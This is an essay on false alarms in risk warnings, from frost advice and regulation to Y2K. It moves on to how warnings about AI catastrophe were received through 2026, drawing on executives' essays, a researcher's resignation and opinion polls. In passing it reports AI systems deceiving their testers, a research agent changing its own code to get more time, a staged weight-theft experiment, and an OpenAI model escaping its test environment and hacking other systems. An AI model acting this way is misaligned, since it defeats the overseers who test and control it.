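The best aid was wrong in 64 per cent of its recommendations. Salting costs a fifth as much as an untreated frost, so it saves money on average whenever the chance of frost is above 20 per cent, even though most such nights stay above freezing. The students gave their highest trust ratings to the aid that missed 11 of the 18 frosts, but they did not follow its advice any more closely.

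Students made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of frost along with the advice helped much more. The participants were psychology students playing for a few dollars, and the differences in trust were under half a point. Still, people who warn only when they are nearly certain may be trusted more even though their advice is worse.

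Fear of the cry-wolf effect can itself do harm. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, points out that officials facing floods and bushfires may play down a threat or delay a warning because they worry that the public will tire of the message. Silence can damage trust in them more than a false alarm would. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with the failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. The evacuation was later judged favourably even though no major eruption followed, while the failures to warn brought lasting criticism.

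### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, but the rate may be different for warnings about chemicals, medicines and pollution. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases in which someone claimed that governments had regulated something harmless, and checked each claim against the science. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, lists the results.

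A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. The researchers relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on reviews by national bodies, then on journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
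| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were limits on irradiated food, a decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned, and the American vaccination campaign against swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu that resembled the strain of 1918, and one died. The experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the campaign in December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then there were 107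 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal. The flu did not return that winter, and the government later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers' criteria could label a non-existent risk as real. For example, he said they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. A commentary published by Cambridge Network complained that they had classed genetically modified crops, power lines and Teflon as undecided. Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a somewhat different number.

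The definition also makes false positives hard to find, because it is difficult to prove that something is harmless. At the time of the 2013 chapter, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had declared only one substance probably not carcinogenic to humans. Even a small risk could count as real. Acid rain qualified because it had damaged certain sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir at high altitude, although most American forests showed no known harm. A warning that exaggerates a real danger therefore counts as correct. The 28 real risks also include the link between hormone therapy and breast cancer, though many doctors now think that warning covered too many women.

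A false alarm damages the credibility of warnings whether or not a regulator acted on it. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the claim that there was one frightened British parents and vaccination rates fell, even though it led to no regulation. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would give 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, making 35 per cent of the settled cases false alarms. That figure is probably too high, since some of the 11 may have been real. The sample is also biased against the warners, because critics chose the cases as examples of overreaction. Nobody knows what share of all warnings are false, but even this sample contained more real hazards than proven false alarms.

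### Dangers averted and dates missed

A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Programmers feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail, and governments and companies spent billions on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had panicked over nothing.

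The quiet New Year's Day in 2000 was weak evidence that the Y2K warnings had been a false alarm. Suppose someone thought it 50 per cent likely that unrepaired computers would fail badly, and was 95 per cent confident that the repairs would work. After the quiet day, their estimate of the danger without repairs should still have been 49 per cent. If nobody had repaired anything, and a real fault had a 95 per cent chance of causing visible failures, a quiet day should have lowered their estimate to 5 per cent.

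Places where nobody acted on a warning provide better evidence. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world in the winter of 1976–77, even in countries that had not vaccinated anyone, so the vaccination campaign cannot have prevented an epidemic. The Year 2000 computer problem is less clear-cut. Programmers could confirm that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching unrepaired software go wrong. But critics noted that Italy, which had prepared much less than the United States, also had little trouble. Countries that did little may have benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired elsewhere. Still, some of the people who warned about the fault probably exaggerated the damage it would cause.

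Dangers that were averted tend to be listed as false alarms. Critics had included acid rain and ozone depletion among the 88 alleged false alarms, but Hansen and colleagues classed both as real dangers.

Other warnings are right about the danger but wrong about the date. Official statistics count these as false alarms, as when a tornado strikes after the warning has expired or just outside the area it covered. Listeners should lower their estimate of the danger only as far as the predicted timing justifies. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 50 per cent likely to be real, and is told that, if real, it has a 90 per cent chance of striking within five years. After five years without harm, a listener who accepts that timing should put the danger at 9 per cent. If the predicted chance of harm within five years had been only 30 per cent, the estimate would still be 41 per cent.

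The listener can also decide that the warner misjudged the timing, and so lower their estimate of the danger by less. This is reasonable when the evidence for the danger is separate from the evidence for the date. A geologist can know that a fault will slip without knowing when. It is less reasonable if the warner keeps postponing the date and never says what would be evidence against the danger itself.

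### The Lemoine effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think that early false alarms about AI make later warnings less credible. They make this case in *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it. When the technology improves, people have learned not to take the subject seriously, so it is hard to raise again.

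One argument against waiting for a "warning shot", an incident so shocking that the world acts, is that several incidents people once said would be taken seriously have already happened. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them, and an AI system built to do research tried to change its own code to get more time. According to this argument, each system was too weak to be dangerous, so people got used to such behaviour before it mattered.

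The claim that the most easily alarmed people speak first is sound, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose 1,000 engineers work with a system, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of wrongly deciding that it is dangerous. Even if the system is harmless, the chance that at least one will raise the alarm is 99 per cent, so a single alarm is almost no evidence of danger. If the system were dangerous and one engineer in ten noticed, about 100 would speak up, compared with about five if it were harmless. The public should therefore leave its opinion unchanged after the first alarm and pay attention to how many independent people follow.

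An old reason for dismissing a warning may or may not still apply to newer models. LaMDA's developers had trained it to imitate human writing, so it could have claimed to have feelings whether or not it had any. That is still a reason to doubt the same claim from a much more capable model trained in the same way. But if people dismissed a deceptive model because it was too weak to do harm, that reason stops applying as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares are most persuasive about this second kind of dismissal.

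The weather evidence does not support a strong version of the Lemoine effect, in which one foolish alarm ends serious discussion of a subject. Most tornado warnings that residents of the American Southeast hear are false alarms, yet many residents still act on them. However, they know from experience that tornadoes kill, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so false alarms about AI may damage credibility more. The weather studies also measured trust in a single official source, so they cannot show whether people who laughed at one engineer would ignore a different one.

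An apparent false alarm can discourage later action, but it does not always do so. After the 1925 inquiry found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, the question stayed largely closed for forty years, although the early warners had been right. But when a new swine flu spread around the world in 2009, the US government organised mass vaccination again, despite the embarrassment of its 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. Alarm can also persist after the evidence has refuted it, as it did with the MMR vaccine. Ridicule does not seem to have closed the subject of machine consciousness either, since the chatbot instructions that Yudkowsky and Soares quote describe it as an open question.

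False alarms may discourage potential warners more than they make audiences doubt warnings. Engineers who see a colleague ridiculed have a reason to keep quiet, just as officials who fear public fatigue are tempted to delay a flood warning. Nobody has measured this effect among AI researchers.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At a conference in late 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. The investor Sarah Guo argued there that people had also feared earlier technologies, including trains and electricity, would end the world.

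Advocates reply that those fears were much smaller. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires that had killed people. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he feared it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists were confident that it was safe. Many leading researchers do share the fear about AI. This is a good answer to Guo, although agreement among experts is not proof, as the unanimous vote for the swine flu campaign showed.

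Roose's complaint is harder to settle. One advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. The search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic to the advocate. Critics usually cite calls for caution rather than failed predictions of catastrophe. For example, the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster, and OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 model in 2019 because of concerns about misuse.

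Advocates are right in principle that asking for rules is different from predicting disaster, because even a small chance of an enormous harm can justify a precaution. The public may not make the distinction. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that did not come true, but 35 per cent described it as a warning with no good grounds. Some proposals have made the second description easy to apply. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict requirements for models above a threshold of training computation that Meta's freely available Llama 2 had already passed. People who use such models for years without trouble may well remember the proposal as a false alarm.

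Advocates also complain about exaggeration on their own side. One social-media account said that Anthropic had caught its Claude model trying to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), without explaining that researchers had set up the situation as an experiment. Some advocates think such messages waste trust. Others put the chance of catastrophe at around 90 per cent and would rather risk their reputations than sound too cautious to prompt urgent action.

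Missed dates will probably test the credibility of people warning about AI more than anything they have said so far. Yudkowsky has declined to give dates, so he can't miss a deadline, but his warnings are harder to check. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he missed that forecast before 2043. The advocate who ran the Twitter search set a stricter test, saying it will be fair to conclude that the movement cried wolf if no AI able to overpower humanity exists by the mid-2030s.

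## How warnings about AI have been received

AI is a good test of whether lock-in weakens warnings, because some of the same people have given much the same warning at every stage of the technology's spread. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, when he had nothing to sell. He was still discussing it in September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public. If adoption makes people doubt a warning, they should have believed his later warnings less than his early ones.

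### Before there was anything to buy

In October 2013 Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worried about superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the 62-page conversation. Scott Alexander points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that at the time neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

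By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, on a safety team of two. He said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to persuade them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Hedley was a party to the dispute, but if his account is right, competition was enough to defeat a warning before the public had any AI product to depend on, much as it had been with leaded petrol in the 1920s.

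In February 2019 OpenAI warned that people might use its model GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text in a convincing style, to mass-produce fake news and spam. The company released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The charge that AI companies use fear as marketing therefore predates the mass market for their products, so adoption cannot be its only cause.

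Holding GPT-2 back for nine months caused little disruption because hardly anybody relied on it. It also gave critics an example they still cite of a feared model that did no visible harm.

### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and tens of millions of people were soon using chatbots. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in which it ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

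Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement about extinction but not the letter asking for a pause, and no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company the same year. The heads of the companies said the hazard was real but would not risk falling behind their competitors because of it.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, resigned from Google in May 2023 after ten years so that he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Critics asked why he had not spoken sooner. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former organiser of staff protests at Google, complained that Hinton had not stood up for Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Hinton replied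 that Gebru's concerns were less serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Whittaker objected that the harms AI was already doing were existential for the people who suffered them.

Hinton said he spoke out in 2023 because he had changed his mind. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but the latest chatbots convinced him that they were much closer. This new evidence is a good excuse for his earlier silence, and listeners could see the chatbots for themselves. It does not resolve Whittaker's complaint, because the risks that Gebru described were already known inside Google. That complaint is a fair reason to question Hinton's judgement about which dangers deserved a public stand, but it has no bearing on how dangerous a superintelligent machine would be.

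### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

In January 2026, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage" and warned that superhuman AI could do civilisation-scale damage unless governments acted quickly and well, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings, perhaps because readers had heard the warnings before. A writer at Quartz thought the essay was partly a way of positioning Anthropic, and counted 12 uses of "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's phrase for future AI.

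In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he had not asked for strict rules earlier. To people who judged AI by what it could do in 2023, it looked much like another consumer app, and few policymakers wanted to restrain it. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic expected powerful AI to be dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take, and it feared that early laws would impose pointless duties and miss the main risks. It therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

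Amodei thought the evidence had since become undeniable, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model announced in April, could find and exploit serious flaws in software. He now wanted independent testers to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block any model that failed, as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. He worried that existing efforts were at least a year behind the technology.

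This is a reasonable answer to anyone who asks why he waited, but a company with purely commercial motives might have done the same, favouring light rules while it was growing and strict ones once it was a leader. The proposal's details support both readings. The tests would apply to Anthropic's own models from the start, and the threshold would exempt small developers, but a rich company can afford tests that a challenger just above the threshold might struggle to pay for.

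If Amodei is right about the reception in 2023 and 2024, early warnings about AI failed because people could see so little evidence for them, and they became more believable as the technology spread and improved. This is nearly the opposite of what the lock-in argument predicts.

### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. He accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached 100 million people within two days. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the posts in which Jan Leike,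 a senior safety researcher, announced his departure from OpenAI in 2024.

Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill humanity in the next decade at over 10 per cent. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI down.

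Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceX all supported a possible pause over one weekend. Musk and Altman also endorsed the idea. In 2023 Altman had signed only the statement about extinction, and as recently as April he had dismissed Anthropic's warning about Mythos as marketing.

Politicians also reacted within the first 36 hours, according to the September instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

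Coxon's posts spread much further than the similar warnings Amodei and others had been giving for years. He was probably giving up shares worth millions of dollars, which made him more believable than an executive. He also posted a few weeks after the public learned of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems.

### Capture, marketing and a share sale

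Critics have accused the AI companies of several motives. The most political charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Olson names David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who have repeatedly argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker was gentler. He thought Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

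A company gains from a slowdown only if its larger market share makes up for the smaller market. Suppose a leading company expects to hold 25 per cent of the AI market, and a slowdown would make that market 30 per cent smaller. The company breaks even only if keeping rivals out raises its share to about 36 per cent. Keeping rivals out is therefore a plausible motive for a company that fears being overtaken, but much less so for one that expects to stay ahead without help.

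Some people suspect that AI companies' warnings are marketing, since a product powerful enough to end the world must also be able to do routine work for customers. Anthropic's share sale strengthened this suspicion. In mid-September, days after Amodei's essay, observers expected the company to seek 100 billion dollars from investors at a valuation of 2 trillion. It filed on 26 October, according to a Fortune report that month on its share structure. Yet global markets dipped on the Monday after the companies endorsed a pause, as investors considered how a slowdown would affect growth. A company that only wanted a high share price would be unlikely to have suggested a pause that week.

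Experts and former government evaluators made a milder charge in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. They thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Olson describes a similar worry about METR, an organisation that tests AI models and evaluated the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator, but sceptics point to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR.

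Many of the accusers have financial interests too. Gurley and Baker invest in technology. Executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft favour open models, which customers can download and adapt. Strict rules might restrict those models. Listeners who discount Amodei's warnings because he owns shares should discount the accusers' claims for the same reason.

Another complaint is hypocrisy. Axios asks why companies that warn of a coming danger are racing to build it. The blogger paddo notes that Amodei agreed with Coxon and then published a plan to keep building, and concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. Anthropic could reply that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful rivals. Only the company knows how far that reasoning explains its conduct, and a company motivated by money would give the same reply.

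### Alexander's reply

In October Alexander answered the people who call these warnings a corporate plot. He offers three pieces of evidence.

AI experts with no ties to big companies are just as worried as those inside them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton put the chance of destruction at between 10 and 50 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing 2 million dollars in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried, and runs an AI company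 worth 3 billion dollars.

This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. Alexander slightly overstates the case when he says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton had worked for Google until he resigned. The survey's respondents also chose to answer a questionnaire about AI's future, so they may worry more than colleagues who ignored it. Even so, it is implausible that roughly 800 worried researchers were conspiring.

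Alexander's second piece of evidence is that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei's 2013 conversation and 2017 interview are hard to explain as marketing for a firm he had not yet founded. His belief in the hazard is therefore probably genuine, but he could still favour a remedy that happens to suit his firm. The charge of capture concerns his proposal that the government should test models above a threshold of computing power, which he did not make in 2013.

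Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be incredibly dumb. Both the market dip and the polls in which most people distrust the heads of AI companies support him, since a campaign to win favour by frightening people would be going badly. But his argument does not fully answer Sacks and Gurley, because a company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to help write it and needs no plot to do so.

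### Sincere and possibly mistaken

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, David Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, accepts that the people warning about AI are sincere but argues that this is no reason to believe them. He says that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to improving its members' reasoning, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them ideologues with almost unlimited money. He also expects Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety, which would make resigning a smaller sacrifice than it seemed.

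Sacks suspects that the companies misreport what they believe, while Karpf suspects that they believe something false because of the people they associate with. Alexander's evidence about 2013 counts only against Sacks's suspicion. It may even support Karpf's, since it shows that Amodei was talking with Yudkowsky, a founder of the Rationalist movement.

Karpf is right that agreement within a close circle counts for less than it appears to. If 100 colleagues have persuaded one another, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to 100. The best reply is the survey of conference researchers, because few academics who present machine learning papers are Rationalists, and over half of those surveyed still saw a serious chance of catastrophe. Karpf's point also doesn't apply to the test results and incidents that outsiders can check.

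Karpf doubts the hazard that AI companies describe and distrusts the people who describe it, but he still wants to slow the industry down by fighting data centres and letting what he regards as a financial bubble burst. He is more willing to act than most people who believe the warnings, because he expects AI to do a good deal of ordinary harm. Many people may support restrictions on AI for similar reasons, and pollsters who count them as convinced by the warnings will overestimate how well the warnings worked.

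### What Americans told pollsters

Several organisations polled Americans about AI in 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) report the results of Politico's September survey of over 2,000 adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a national survey of adults released on 30 September.

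| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, June | Think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |
| The Argument, June | Name AI among their two top issues | 6% |
| Politico, September | See at least a "moderate" risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September | Think AI leaders' warnings are a marketing stunt | 26% |
| Politico, September | Think AI is advanced enough that development should pause | 48% |
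| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Support independent safety standards even if they slow AI down | 86% |

Many people believed AI was a hazard, but how many depends on the question's wording. Politico's 63 per cent includes 26 per cent who saw only a moderate risk, 20 per cent who saw a significant one and 17 per cent who thought extinction almost certain. Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who thinks the chance is one in fifty can honestly say yes. Quinnipiac also asked which worried respondents more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm while 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.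 The best measure of firm belief is The Argument's finding that 27 per cent called extinction likely.

Many Americans worried about AI while distrusting the companies behind it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so at least 47 per cent must have held both views. Only 26 per cent in the Politico poll thought the warnings were a marketing stunt, so many people distrusted these leaders without thinking the warnings were a stunt. A 75-year-old Democrat in New Jersey, quoted in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, thought many companies were trying to do good but put profit first, which might lead them to cut corners on safety.

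Readiness to act is harder to measure, because people can support a rule in a survey without giving anything up. The Argument's question about top issues is a stricter test, and voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Of all voters, 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did. So about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else. That 2 per cent is only about 60 people, and rounding alone could erase the difference.

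Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger from AI stays theoretical for people who do not see it in their own lives. This matters, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which cites evidence that campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns changed policy by making the public treat those issues as important. It also notes that the AI industry's political funds are working to elect legislators who would avoid regulation.

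Support for a pause also depends heavily on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent favoured one, including 58 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 44 per cent of Donald Trump's. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing over stopping. Some of the 48 per cent in the Politico poll probably wanted a slowdown but weren't offered that option.

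### Did the September warnings change anything?

Public support for regulation was already high before Coxon resigned. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI safety, but Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found similar support. Of 1,690 adults surveyed a week later, 89 per cent wanted companies to disclose safety tests and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky system. Support this high left little room for the September warnings to increase it.

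General opinion of AI was also poor before September, though pollsters disagreed about how poor. An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, found that 57 per cent said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and only 26 per cent viewed it favourably (The Washington Times, 2026). *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of 2,011 registered voters polled by HarrisX in July viewed it favourably. NBC's respondents were much more likely to give neither a good nor a bad opinion, but that cannot explain the whole gap, since unfavourable views outnumbered favourable ones in NBC's poll but not in HarrisX's.

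The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. If years of uneventful use reassured people, opinion should have improved as use grew. In September, 53 per cent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, although the Mythos announcement, the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation all came in between. But that question is about daily life, so it could miss a change in beliefs about extinction.

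Polls in October suggest that concern lasted. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters also wanted new regulations.

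Politicians did much less than one would expect from these figures. In *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, Wilkins (2026) complained on 19 September that neither party was willing to take up the public's mistrust of AI companies before the midterm elections. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Someone who fully believed the warnings could make the same objection, since it concerns the consequences of acting. Olson blames the slow response on a lack of trust in the companies, and adds that a slowdown might restrict the cheap Chinese models on which some American businesses rely. Distrust gave opponents an argument, but businesses' reliance on these models and the rivalry with China would have delayed a response even if everyone had trusted Amodei.

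### Whom people believe

The best evidence on which messages persuade people comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

In July the script argued that people should fear catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that the July groups had treated as conjecture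 seemed real to the August groups.

Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it also changed other parts of the script, including an open admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the August groups cannot show how much of the improvement came from the incident. Still, a story that people could picture was more persuasive than statements from three executives with a stake in the outcome, as the research on interested speakers predicts.

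Personal experience also influenced participants' views in the focus groups. Participants in July were not impressed by the claim that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it did not think it had made *them* dumber, but they readily believed it about children. This matches the studies of familiar products, and the harm was one that users thought they could judge for themselves. Nobody has experienced losing control of a superintelligent machine, which may be why heavy use of chatbots does so little to reassure people about that risk.

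In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific rules, such as compulsory testing by the Department of Energy, than to "more regulation" in general. In August, liberals also welcomed the specific rules, though some feared that companies would flout them. In July, participants supported the rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for such rules without convincing people that AI could cause human extinction.

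The effect of adoption on the credibility of AI warnings is hard to isolate because much else changed between 2023 and 2026. As chatbots spread, models also became far more capable, companies disclosed alarming incidents, and electricity bills and data centres turned many people against the industry. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo regards opposition to data centres as separate from the fear of extinction. The polls are also all American.

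A pollster could at least test Alexander's argument about motives. Half the respondents would read Amodei's 2026 warning on its own, and the other half would also learn that he had discussed the same danger in 2013, before he had a company. With 1,000 people in each half, the pollster could probably detect a difference of five or six percentage points in the share who called the warning a marketing stunt.

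## When to raise AI safety concerns

In late 2026, hundreds of millions of people already use AI, but many people who warn about it are most afraid of systems that nobody has built yet. It can therefore be too late to easily change the AI already in use but still early enough to change future systems.

### How far AI is locked in

Everyday use of AI is widespread but easy to change. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. The company had reported 900 million in February and, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), passed a billion by the end of July. Only about one user in twelve pays, and the others can open a rival chatbot within a minute. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can change the model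 for everybody at once, which nobody could do with the asbestos in buildings. Withdrawing chatbots altogether would be much harder because a billion people are used to them.

Businesses have adopted AI quickly but not yet deeply. In September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the US Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau widened its question to cover any business function. The share answering yes to the new question rose from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates that the share among firms with at least 250 staff averaged 40.7 per cent over the latest six surveys.

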